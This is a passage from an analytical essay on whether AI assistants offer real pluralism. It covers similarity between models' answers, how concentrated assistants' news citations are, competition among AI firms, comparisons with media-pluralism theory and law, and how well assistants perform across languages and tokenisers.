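Models can also come to resemble each other without sharing weights. One route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a new model to imitate its answers. This is a cheap way to copy skills, and the new model may also pick up the older one's phrasing and emphasis. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *CADEP AI Digest* (2026) lists accusations from February 2026 by OpenAI against DeepSeek, and by Anthropic against several Chinese laboratories, that they had distilled American models. Both accusers compete with the laboratories they accused. Even if the accusations are true, they wouldn't show how much of a model's outlook survives distillation. Some of it evidently does not, since Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and American models described political figures quite differently.

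Accidental copying is harder to avoid. The web now contains a lot of text that assistants wrote, and every developer who collects web pages collects some of it. Developers also start from much the same books, websites and code, and train their models to give answers that raters like. If raters at different companies like the same tidy, agreeable answers, the companies will independently arrive at similar assistants.

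Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar AI models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of real English-language conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, on settings that allow plenty of randomness. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. On the resulting scale, identical answers score 1, and two answers picked at random from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2.

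Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, even though they come from rival companies in China and the United States. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A single model's answers were also similar to each other. In 79% of cases, its 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

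Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, because companies keep their training methods secret, but they suggest shared data sources or contamination with AI-written text. They also collected 31,250 human judgments of the answers, with 25 people judging each item. The automated judges that developers use to score answers matched human judgments less well where people disagreed with each other. A model trained on such scores would learn to produce answers that fit one consensus idea of quality, even for requests where tastes differ.

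*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) found the evidence weaker than it looks. It points out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will score well above a random pair on similarity even if their ideas have nothing in common. To allow for this, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported for different models, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

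Some similarity remains after this correction, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But neither team collected answers from people, and twenty-five strangers asked to describe an iPhone case might also give similar answers.

The two teams also disagree about Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors, 80.5% included a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with a few others such as a glacier and a candle. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, 90.2% of answers had a river and only 3.3% had weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong,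 but the answers still varied little, since at least four in five used a river in both datasets.

The example is unusually favourable to the hivemind claim, however. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A user who wants an unusual metaphor can probably get one by asking, but most people presumably take the first one offered.

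LeCun's argument depends less on whether assistants use similar metaphors than on whether they make similar judgments about politics, religion or history. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different makers still differ, at least on politics. Two assistants can write the same advertisement and still disagree about a Hong Kong dissident. The number of independent assistants therefore depends partly on the subject, and nobody has a single figure for it. Both studies of open-ended writing were in English, so they don't show whether models are more or less alike in Hindi or Swahili.

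Algorithmic monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same system, or on systems that fail in the same way. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 why this can be harmful even if the shared system is good. In their model, two employers hire from one pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own judgment or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each employer may be better off with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both use it, they make the same mistakes, and together they can end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their own judgment.

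Checking ChatGPT's answer against DeepSeek's helps only if the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If both learned a mistake from the same text, their agreement will make the user more confident in that mistake.

### Which news sources assistants cite

In Britain, assistants don't appear to make up for their small number by leading people to a wide range of sources. Roa Powell and Carsten Jung, of the Institute for Public Policy Research, put 100 invented questions about UK news to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, and found that the answers drew on a narrow range of prominent news brands. Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used their figures to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for each tool from the shares of the ten most cited brands. All four tools were far more concentrated than any of the ways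 of getting news for which he had 2017 figures, including search, social media, television and printed newspapers.

Nielsen warns that the two sets of data are not alike. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what real people read, whereas the AI figures come from questions that researchers made up. The two sets are also nine years apart, and British news may have become more concentrated in that time for other reasons.

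*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) supports the direction of his finding with estimates of the visits that assistants and ordinary search engines sent to 8,082 news and media sites. In 2025 the index for ordinary search was 57, equivalent to about 175 equally popular sites. For the five assistants it ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, equivalent to about 60 and 21 sites. Perplexity's index rose from roughly 260 at its entry to about 590 by the end of 2025. These numbers would count as low in a market for products, but they cover thousands of sites and can't be compared with an index based on ten brands.

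The sites that assistants favoured had factual accuracy ratings, from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, that were on average 13% to 33% better than those of the sites people reached through search. Academic journals and foundations gained share at the expense of newspapers, which received 23.6% of search visits but only 6% to 13% of visits from assistants. This may be an improvement for someone with a medical question, but it is less clearly one for someone looking for local news, such as what the town council did last week.

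Other audits that Zhou and colleagues review mostly found the same narrowing. One found fewer little-known sources in Google's AI summaries than in traditional search, and another found that models asked for the latest news named fewer outlets than Google News. But a third found that 37% of the sites AI search cited were missing from traditional results, so AI search also shows people some sources they would not otherwise have seen.

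Publishers also affect concentration by blocking assistants. By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT from retrieving their pages. The sites that blocked assistants were mostly reliable, and newspapers were heavily over-represented among them. Blocking Perplexity cut a site's visits from it by 46% to 48%. The lost visits went mainly to large publishers that had stayed accessible, so each large publisher that blocked it made the remaining ones more dominant.

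Large publishers can also charge AI companies for content they would otherwise withhold. Some of the brands that figure prominently in the British study have commercial deals with AI companies, though nobody has established how much of their prominence is due to the deals and how much to being well known. As Dragomir observed, such licences mostly leave out local, indigenous and non-English journalism. A small Wolof news site that blocked the assistants would lose readers and have little chance of a fee, and if it stayed open, the assistants would use its reporting without paying.

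Using more than one assistant widens the range of sources somewhat. Powell and Jung found that each tool favoured a different selection of outlets, which modestly supports premise 5.

### Evidence of competition

The strongest reason to doubt that a few firms have a lasting hold is how quickly their shares have changed. In February 2025, ChatGPT had 76.5% of web visits among the same seven assistants. By May 2026 it had 53.7%, before recovering slightly. The index fell from about 6,040 in February 2025 to 3,970 in October 2026, equivalent to a rise from 1.7 to 2.5 equal-sized competitors. Claude's share rose from 1.4% to 11.7% over the same period.

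Prices have also fallen. In May 2026, OpenAI's main model, GPT-5.5, cost $30 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. By October, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10, though OpenAI's top model still cost $50. DeepSeek charges $3.48 for its open-weight V4 Pro. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a company or government that falls out with its American supplier has an alternative.

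However, the gains have gone to a small group of companies that were already established. Google owned the world's main search engine, and Anthropic was one of the leading AI laboratories. DeepSeek and Perplexity have struggled to keep their users. DeepSeek's share of web visits jumped to 12.1% in early 2025 but has since fallen to 3.5%, and Perplexity lost 60% of its visits in a year.

Competition also controls prices better than it controls bias. Customers leave a company over problems they notice, such as a higher bill or code that doesn't run, so a hidden bias like the one in the autocomplete experiments gives them no reason to switch.

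## Media pluralism and how far the comparison holds

LeCun wants many AI assistants for the same reason that the world needs a varied press. Over decades of debate, courts and scholars have given more than one reason for a varied press, and a set of assistants could satisfy some of them but not others.

### Why democracies protect a varied press

The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made an influential case for spreading media ownership among many people. Baker (2002) argued in *Media Concentration* that a democracy gives each citizen one vote as a matter of political equality, and should spread the power to shape opinion widely for the same reason. He objected to one owner having many outlets, but he didn't want everyone to have an equal audience, and a popular newspaper could grow as large as its readers liked.

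Baker also saw dispersed ownership as a safeguard. His standard example of the danger was Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and used them to get himself elected prime minister. Having many owners makes the media harder to corrupt, since a government or a rich company has to bribe or threaten each of them. Owners with other businesses are easier to threaten. When the New York Times began a series on problems with prescription medicines, drug companies threatened to withdraw advertising from medical magazines that it also owned. (The Times published the series and sold the magazines.)

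Baker's *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership* argues that a media system, like a nuclear power plant, should be designed to avoid any unnecessary risk of disaster, even if no disaster has happened yet. LeCun similarly says that control by three companies is dangerous, however good their intentions.

Baker's remaining argument, about quality, was that local owners and owners close to the journalism would care less about profit and spend more on good reporting. This is a guess about newspaper owners, and it is hard to see how it applies to companies that build language models. One reviewer of his book *Media Concentration and Democracy* objected that he had not adequately defended any of his three arguments, in theory or with evidence.

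The legal scholar Daniel Ho and the political scientist Kevin Quinn classified newspaper editorials on Supreme Court decisions, published before and after five mergers, as liberal or conservative, and found no systematic loss of variety. Baker criticised their methods, but his main reply was that they had measured the wrong thing. He cared about how people come to agree or disagree, and so about whether the sources are independent, rather than about variety of opinion for its own sake. On this view, there is no problem if fifty independent editors all condemn a bad law.

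If Baker is right, it does not matter much that different assistants often give similar answers, as long as their makers reached those answers independently. The answers are not independent if the assistants agree because their makers trained them on the same text or on each other's output.

The Finnish media scholar Kari Karppinen also thinks that pluralism is about power, but he puts less weight on the number of owners. His *Rethinking Media Pluralism* (2013) argues that policymakers have confused pluralism with consumer choice and competition, when they should ask who gets heard and who doesn't. A hundred separately owned outlets can all ignore the same people. Dragomir similarly argues that a market can be economically competitive while all the voices in it depend on the same politicians or serve the same interests.

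European law partly supports this view. In July 1999 Italy gave the company Centro Europa 7 a licence for a national television channel, but no frequencies to broadcast on. A series of temporary laws let existing channels keep their frequencies, and the company stayed off the air until June 2009. In *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated the right to freedom of expression. The Court held that pluralism requires broadcasters to have effective access to the market, so that programmes overall reflect "as far as possible the variety of opinions encountered in the society". It found that the existence of several channels, or a theoretical chance to enter the market, is not enough. Governments therefore have a duty to pass laws that secure pluralism, as well as a duty not to interfere with broadcasters. The Court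 added that dominance by a state or public broadcaster can do the same harm as dominance by a private group.

However, the Court ruled against Italy mainly because the temporary laws were too vague for the company to foresee when it would get its frequencies. It did not measure how varied Italian programmes were. The case also concerned only broadcasting, which the Court considered more powerful than print because sound and pictures reach people in their homes. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) applies the Court's principle to generative AI. The principle seems to extend naturally to assistants that talk to people at home, but the judgment does not settle whether it does.

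### Three kinds of pluralism

Media scholars use separate words for different kinds of variety.

*External pluralism* is variety from many independently controlled outlets. Britain's national newspapers have it, since the Guardian and the Daily Telegraph have different owners and opposing editorial views on most things. *Internal pluralism* is a variety of views within one outlet, which the BBC aims for when it invites several parties onto one programme. *Exposure diversity* is the variety people actually encounter. A town with twenty newspapers has very little of it if each resident reads only the paper that matches their own views.

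According to Karppinen's *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, policymakers have traditionally assumed that many media owners would produce varied content, and that varied content would lead to varied reading. He doubts both steps. Researchers have struggled to establish how ownership affects content, and people with more choice may choose more of what they already like.

The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) in Florence measures the conditions for media pluralism in Europe every year, with part of the funding coming from the European Union. For its *Media Pluralism Monitor*, CMPF works with experts on 31 countries to combine about 200 variables per country into 20 indicators in four areas: basic protections, the media market, political independence and social inclusion. Each country gets a percentage risk score. According to CMPF's *MPM 2025 results* (2025), the scores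 now fall into six bands, from very low to very high risk.

An overall score can hide a high risk in one area. CMPF's *France 2026* (2026) gives France an overall risk score of 46%, which counts as medium-low. Its score for the market alone is 71%, and the other three areas, at 34% to 40%, bring the average down. The scores describe France's media system, so they don't show what any one French person reads.

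The press is often less varied than people assume when they compare AI assistants with it. In its 2026 results, CMPF reports that concentration is the greatest risk to media pluralism in Europe, both among media companies and among the digital services that lead people to them. In Belgium, the publisher Rossel won approval to take over its rival IPM, which gives it sole or joint control of every French-language printed daily in the country.

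### Whether people read the variety on offer

Television gave researchers a good test of what happens when people have more choice, because the number of channels grew so fast. The American political scientist Markus Prior found in the 2000s that cable television and the internet had split the audience. When the few available channels all showed news in the early evening, people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news anyway. Given more channels, they switched to entertainment, knew less about politics and voted less. People who liked news watched more of it and learned more.

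The web offered far more variety than cable, but most people used little of it. In 2011 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro published a measure of how far American conservatives and liberals used different news sources. They calculated the average conservative share of the audience for outlets that conservatives used, then subtracted the same average for outlets that liberals used. The result would be 0 if both groups used the same outlets and 100 if they shared none. It was 7.5 for news websites, 10.4 for national newspapers and 1.8 for broadcast television news. Conservatives and liberals overlapped online because most of them visited the same few large sites. This eases the worry that people live in separate bubbles, but it also means that thousands of smaller sites had made little difference to what most people read.

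In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less and changed some of their opinions. Most of them then went back to Fox, and the effects largely faded.

A varied supply therefore makes varied reading possible but does little to bring it about. This is a problem for LeCun's claim that knowledge grows when people argue with each other, but less so for Baker's safeguards. A reader who never opens a rival newspaper still benefits when it exposes a corrupt minister, because the news soon spreads.

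### The earlier quarrel over news and culture

A worry like LeCun's about culture also arose in the 1970s, when four Western news agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's foreign news. An editor in Lagos often learned what had happened in a neighbouring country from an agency in London or Paris. Governments of developing countries complained that news flowed in one direction and that foreigners decided which of their affairs counted as news. They called for a "new world information and communication order".

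UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride to study the complaint. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, largely accepted that the flow was unbalanced and recommended that developing countries build up their own news agencies and broadcasters. It also called for an end to censorship. Many Western governments and newspapers distrusted this call because some of the keenest supporters of the new order, including the Soviet Union, controlled their own press. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later, though both also complained about the organisation's politics and management.

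The agencies did have a great deal of power over information, and some of the governments that objected to it wanted that power for themselves. A president who calls for a national assistant today could be worried about such power, want it, or both.

UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions revived the cultural argument, mostly for films, television and music. It recognises that such goods carry identity and values as well as having a price, and it affirms that states may support their own, for example with subsidies or public broadcasting. The convention was adopted by 148 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel against. American officials feared that governments would use it to keep out Hollywood films. The convention forbids anyone to invoke it against human rights, including freedom of expression. But it gives its main rights to states, and a state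 can protect its national cinema without giving its citizens access to a wider range of opinions. The convention therefore does more for fit, as the term was used earlier, than for dispersal of power.

### The comparison as an argument

Written out in full, the analogy behind premise 5 is as follows.

1. Whoever controls a channel that many people depend on for information has power over public opinion.
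2. Democracies should not leave that power with a few owners, so they protect a press with many independent ones.
3. Assistants are becoming a channel of this kind.
4. Assistants resemble the press in the respects that make a variety of owners valuable.
5. Democracies should therefore want a variety of independently controlled assistants.

Earlier sections dealt with steps 1 and 3. Step 4 is the weak point, because assistants resemble newspapers in only some of the relevant respects.

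The similarities between AI assistants and news media mostly concern their owners. Like an editor, an assistant's maker decides which facts to put first and which to leave out, and most users can't check the result. Many makers have other interests to protect, as the New York Times did with its medical magazines. Google, for example, sells advertising and cloud computing to companies that its assistant may have to describe. A government that wanted to influence what assistants tell people could pressure two companies more easily than fifty.

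The differences pull in both directions.

A newspaper prints its mistakes where rivals, politicians and experts can see them. An assistant answers one person in private, and nobody else knows about the answer unless that person complains or a researcher happens to ask the same question. This privacy makes a slant more dangerous, which strengthens the case against depending on one maker. But it also makes a diversity of assistants a weaker remedy, because an honest answer from a rival assistant helps only the person who asked, while a rival newspaper's exposé also protects people who never read it.

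Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so readers with different needs require different newspapers. One assistant can adapt its answers to a farmer and a lawyer, in two languages, so access and fit are weaker reasons for having many assistants. But this adaptation does nothing to disperse power. An assistant that learns what its user likes to hear may also be worse than a newspaper at exposing them to disagreement, and a choice of ten such assistants would not help.

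Küsters (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, complains that ten links have turned into one sentence in a chat window. Someone looking at ten links can see that two newspapers disagree. In the British test of 100 news questions described earlier, a single outlet accounted for 34% of all the journalistic sources in the answers, according to Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026). Users who read only the summary may not notice this reliance on one outlet. This strengthens the case for variety, though a maker could also fix much of the problem by having its assistant report disagreements between sources. Users can also ask an assistant for the other side's view, which they can't do with a newspaper.

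Abiri and Towfigh argue that a religious or minority-language school can choose the books in its library, but if it uses an AI assistant, it also takes in the assumptions that the model learned from the majority's text. No one can remove those assumptions from a model as a librarian removes a book. They add that minorities will never be able to train their own models, since most have neither the money nor enough text. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is cheaper, but they doubt that it changes more than the surface of what the model produces. If they are right, variety has to begin with the base model.

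**No editor is responsible.** Dragomir notes that a newspaper article comes from an organisation with a known owner, editorial line and legal responsibility. With an assistant, one company may run the product, another may have built the model and a third may own the computers. Newsroom staff can also resist an owner. Baker acknowledged that proprietors seldom dictate the news, partly because journalists follow professional routines and some editors resign when an owner interferes. He thought that owners still had great power, mostly through hiring and budgets. The owner of an assistant can act much more directly, as Musk did when he had one of Grok's answers changed overnight. Engineers can object, but they have no tradition of editorial independence to appeal to. These differences strengthen the case for having several owners. They also support making somebody legally responsible, which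 would be worthwhile even with only one assistant.

**People may use only one assistant.** A newspaper reader usually also watches television, hears the radio and talks to people who read something else. If an assistant replaced most of these, its user would lose the accidental variety that comes from using several media. A monopoly would then be more worrying, but a varied supply of assistants would also expose each person to less variety than a varied press does. Much depends on how easily people can change assistants. According to MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026), France's competition authority has asked regulators to watch whether people can switch between AI services on their devices.

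**A leading model costs far more than a newspaper.** Baker explained in 2002 why high costs of this sort can favour a few large producers. A publisher pays once to create the "first copy" of a product, and then pays a little more to deliver it to each customer. Spending more on the first copy is worthwhile if

ΔF ≤ ΔA · (P − V),

where ΔF is the extra spending on the first copy, ΔA is the number of extra customers it attracts, P is what each customer brings in and V is the cost of serving each one. Suppose that a publisher could spend $10 million more and attract a million extra readers, who bring in $12 each. If printing and delivery cost $8 per reader, the publisher gains only $4 million and should not do it. If delivery costs $1, the gain is $11 million and the spending pays. Cheap delivery therefore encourages expensive products that need huge audiences, which Baker called the "Hollywood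 effect". He saw an opposite effect too, because cheap delivery also lets amateurs publish.

An assistant has an enormous first-copy cost. Unlike a web page, it is also expensive to deliver, because every answer uses computing power. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports the French authority's finding that running an AI agent at scale can now cost far more than training its model. In Baker's formula, a high delivery cost (V) weakens the pull towards one giant product. The authority also found that established companies can combine data from their users with material from news publishers and, in some cases, with their own search engines. No newspaper had this advantage to the same degree. On balance, cost makes concentration more likely, which gives more reason to worry about it, but also makes a varied supply harder to achieve, which is a problem for premise 6.

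The comparison is strongest on the power of owners. It gives much less support to the hope that having many assistants would enliven public debate, since even a varied press achieved that only in part, despite the advantage of being public.

### Three test cases

Three imaginary arrangements show how the kinds of pluralism come apart.

| Arrangement | External pluralism | Internal pluralism | Exposure diversity |
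|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant that sets out every main view fairly | None | High | High, if people read the whole answer |
| Ten assistants built on one base model | Partial | Depends on each assistant | Low, if each person uses one that takes a single view |
| One assistant per country | Between countries only | Depends on each assistant | Low, unless the national assistant is balanced |

Europe has had something like the single fair assistant. For decades, many countries gave a public broadcaster a monopoly and required it to carry a range of views. According to Baker, most national courts accepted this, and Italy's was the exception. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter, allowing such a monopoly over frequencies only if there is a pressing need. People who used a fair assistant would probably meet more opinions than most newspaper readers do. However, they would have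 no protection if its owner stopped being fair, and a one-sentence guideline could be enough to tilt its answers, as one did with Grok's claims about abortion.

Someone would also have to decide what fairness means. Karppinen cites the media scholar Denis McQuail's distinction between reflecting opinions in proportion to their support and giving every view equal access. A party with 3% of the vote would get a passing mention under proportional treatment and as much space as the government under equal treatment. Neither approach is neutral, and if a country had only one assistant, the same choice would apply to everyone.

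Ten assistants built on one base model would be like ten newspapers that take all their foreign news from one agency. The assistants' owners could give them different politics, and no owner could control the other nine. But all ten could omit a famine that the base model's training text barely mentioned, unless their owners had them search for it. External pluralism would be weaker still if all ten rented the model from one supplier instead of running their own copies. In LeCun's plan, assistants would also share a base model, but many countries would help to make it.

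American newspapers came close to the third arrangement, with cities in place of countries. Baker reports that 689 American cities and towns had competing daily newspapers in 1910, 181 in 1940, and only 14 in 2002. The country still had more than a thousand dailies, so its press looked varied nationally, but most readers had only one local paper. With one assistant per country, no foreign company could sway the whole world. That would have pleased many of the governments that complained about the news agencies in the 1970s. But each country would still have the kind of dominance that the European Court of Human Rights warned against, whether a company or the state owned the assistant, and the variety between countries would not help people who had only one assistant to use.

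## Linguistic diversity: how well assistants work across languages

An assistant can support a language at four levels: understanding, writing, knowledge and reasoning, and the handling of dialects and registers. An assistant may understand questions in Wolof but answer in Wolof that no native speaker would write. It may write the language well but know less, or reason worse, than it does in English. An assistant that does all this well in the standard language may still fail with a rural dialect or address an elderly person too casually.

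When companies list the languages an assistant supports, they seldom say which level it reaches in each. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a paper about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, Chang (2026) calls such lists an inadequate measure of inclusion. An assistant's ability to produce sentences in people's own language doesn't help them much if they have to switch to another language to get a task done reliably.

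### How much text a language has

A language's share of training text can be far from its share of speakers. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, nearly 1% of the world's population, but very little presence online, while Icelandic has a large online presence with only about 320,000 speakers (Khanna and Li, 2025, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*). English alone makes up roughly two-fifths of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

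Khanna and Li compared how strong 7,613 languages are in daily life with how much of each exists online. They class 27% of them as "Invisible Giants", strong offline but nearly absent from the web, and trace the pattern to colonial rule. The label is an exaggeration, because a language qualifies if it is above the median for strength and below it for online presence, and most of those 2,000 or so languages must have far fewer speakers than Javanese. Colonial history also only partly explains the pattern for Javanese, since most of its speakers know Indonesian, the national language, and do much of their writing in it. They can use an assistant in Indonesian, whereas someone who speaks only Wolof needs one that works in Wolof.

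### Tokenisation

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the word fragments that companies charge for. Developers usually build the tokeniser's vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample. Common English words soon become single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces. Words in Indian scripts also need more merges to become single tokens, because each letter takes three bytes, while an English letter takes one.

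Researchers express the result as a ratio:

P = (tokens for a text in the language) / (tokens for the same text in English).

If a sentence takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, then P = 3. At $10 per million tokens, a thousand such sentences cost $1 in English and $3 in the other language. A model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, holds only 1/P as much, so a window of 120,000 tokens fits 1,200 of the English sentences but only 400 of the others. Answers also take about three times as long to write, since the model produces one token at a time.

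People who use a free app don't pay this bill, though they may get slower answers and an assistant that loses track of a long conversation sooner. The bill is paid by whoever builds a service on a rented model, such as a start-up running a medical helpline in a local language. Such small developers are supposed to supply much of the variety LeCun wants.

Newer tokenisers have greatly narrowed the gap for most large languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table gives P for three tokenisers: the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, the one it introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, and a recent one from the Indian company Sarvam.

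| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Santali, which has its own script, does slightly worse on OpenAI's newer tokeniser than on its older one. Odia needs almost three times as many tokens on the newer tokeniser as Bengali, a closely related language. On Sarvam's tokeniser, Odia needs fewer tokens than Malayalam, so most of the extra tokens come from OpenAI's choice of vocabulary and could be avoided. Many Indians already avoid some of them by typing Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English, which needs only 1.28 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o.

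Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o it would be about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's larger model the Odia bot would cost about 5,000 rupees. That is mostly because GPT-4o is an expensive model, and the estimate leaves out how good the answers are. (The three researchers work for Havon AI, which has a tokeniser of its own for Indian languages.)

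African languages show a similar pattern. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared their tokens per word with English and found a median ratio of 1.88 on GPT-5's tokeniser. The ratio on that tokeniser was 1.52 for Wolof and 7.36 for Amharic, though Amharic's was only 2.47 on the tokeniser of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. N'Ko, a West African script, had a ratio close to 9 on all four tokenisers compared. Counting tokens per word probably exaggerates the penalty for Amharic, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English.

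The newest tokeniser does not always produce the fewest tokens. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards produce roughly 30% more tokens than its earlier ones for the same text. Compared with the median model in that study, they produced from 11% more tokens for Bulgarian to 92% more for German, even though German is a well-resourced language.

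Languages whose words are split into more tokens tend to get worse answers as well as higher bills. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study that found this across 16 African languages. But a language with little text gets both a poor tokeniser and poor training, so the splitting may not be what makes the answers worse. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the two by measuring, in 30 languages, how strongly a model's internal activity showed the pattern associated with behaving as an assistant. A language's share of Common Crawl still predicted the strength of that pattern after controlling for splitting. A better tokeniser would make a language with little text cheaper to use, but it probably wouldn't raise the quality of answers to the level of English.

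### Transfer, and the shortage of native speakers

Assistants would work much worse in languages with little text if they learned each language only from text in that language. During training, models develop similar internal patterns for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages, so a skill learned mostly from English text is partly available in Swahili.

This transfer works much better in larger and newer models. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) measured how far accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped outside English. The drop was 24.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, 2.6 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because it is the same everywhere. A model can't transfer a fact about a Javanese village if nobody has written it down.

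Models also rely on transfer in preference training when a company has few raters for a language, applying preferences learned from speakers of other languages. A rater who doesn't speak Wolof, for example, can't tell whether a Wolof answer is rude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that crowd workers help with preference selection but doesn't give their languages. It also says, "Output quality varies by language."

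Testing has the same problem. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages. One AI model translated the questions and two others checked the translations. Two professional translators per language, both native speakers, then reviewed 280 questions in each of 15 languages. They scored most of the samples highly, but the Yoruba law questions were so poorly translated that the whole category needed retranslating. No native speakers did this review in the other languages. The work still took more than 400 hours and brought the total cost to about $80,000, which helps explain why smaller languages go untested.

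### Results in 2026

The gaps were still wide in 2025. Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models and reported differences of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of text and those with little. A few models scored as low as 0.6% in some African languages. Each question had at most ten options, so guessing would have scored higher. Those models must mostly have failed to give a usable answer.

The best models have since nearly closed the gap on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores on Global-MMLU, another translated exam, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 gets at least 99.2% in 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili, and 98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of *Multilingual support* listed a best Yoruba result of 78.9%, on a different translation of the questions. Cheaper models lag further behind English. Claude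 Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model, gets 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. A free service for poor users is more likely to run on a model of that size.

The results for Google's models are similar. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. On science, it scored 86.5 and 86.1.

These exams are now so easy for the leading models that they may hide differences that harder questions would reveal. They also don't test writing, since the model only has to choose an answer. Translation is a better test of writing, and the results vary more between languages. On the hardest part of *M-GATE* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 for Maltese but 0.65 for Kinyarwanda, 0.63 for Quechua and 0.62 for Fijian, and GPT-5.5 did about the same. Scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable,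 but gaps this large probably reflect real differences in quality. Progress is quick even here, since Claude Opus 4.6 had scored no more than 0.41 for Fijian.

Understanding seems to be the easiest level to reach. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same questions about the same articles in 18 languages. The average gap from the Portuguese baseline was only 0.016. The paper still warns that tests centred on English may overestimate the quality that speakers of low-resource languages get.

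Long tasks reveal weaknesses that single questions miss. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in English and in ten other languages, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower outside English when at least one attempt had to succeed, and 17.5 points lower when all three did. A user who asks an agent to book a clinic appointment will normally ask once, so reliability matters more to them than whether the agent can succeed once in three tries. Flaws in the translated tasks may account for some of the difference between languages.

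A leading model can now handle knowledge and reasoning questions nearly as well in Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili as in English, and only slightly less well in Yoruba. Speakers of Quechua, Fijian and Kinyarwanda still get noticeably worse translations. Most of the world's languages are not included in any of these tests.

### Switching to English

Many people who could use their own language with an assistant choose English. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 89.5% of respondents whose main language wasn't English said they switched to another language, mostly English, when using AI. The main reason they gave was better, more accurate answers.

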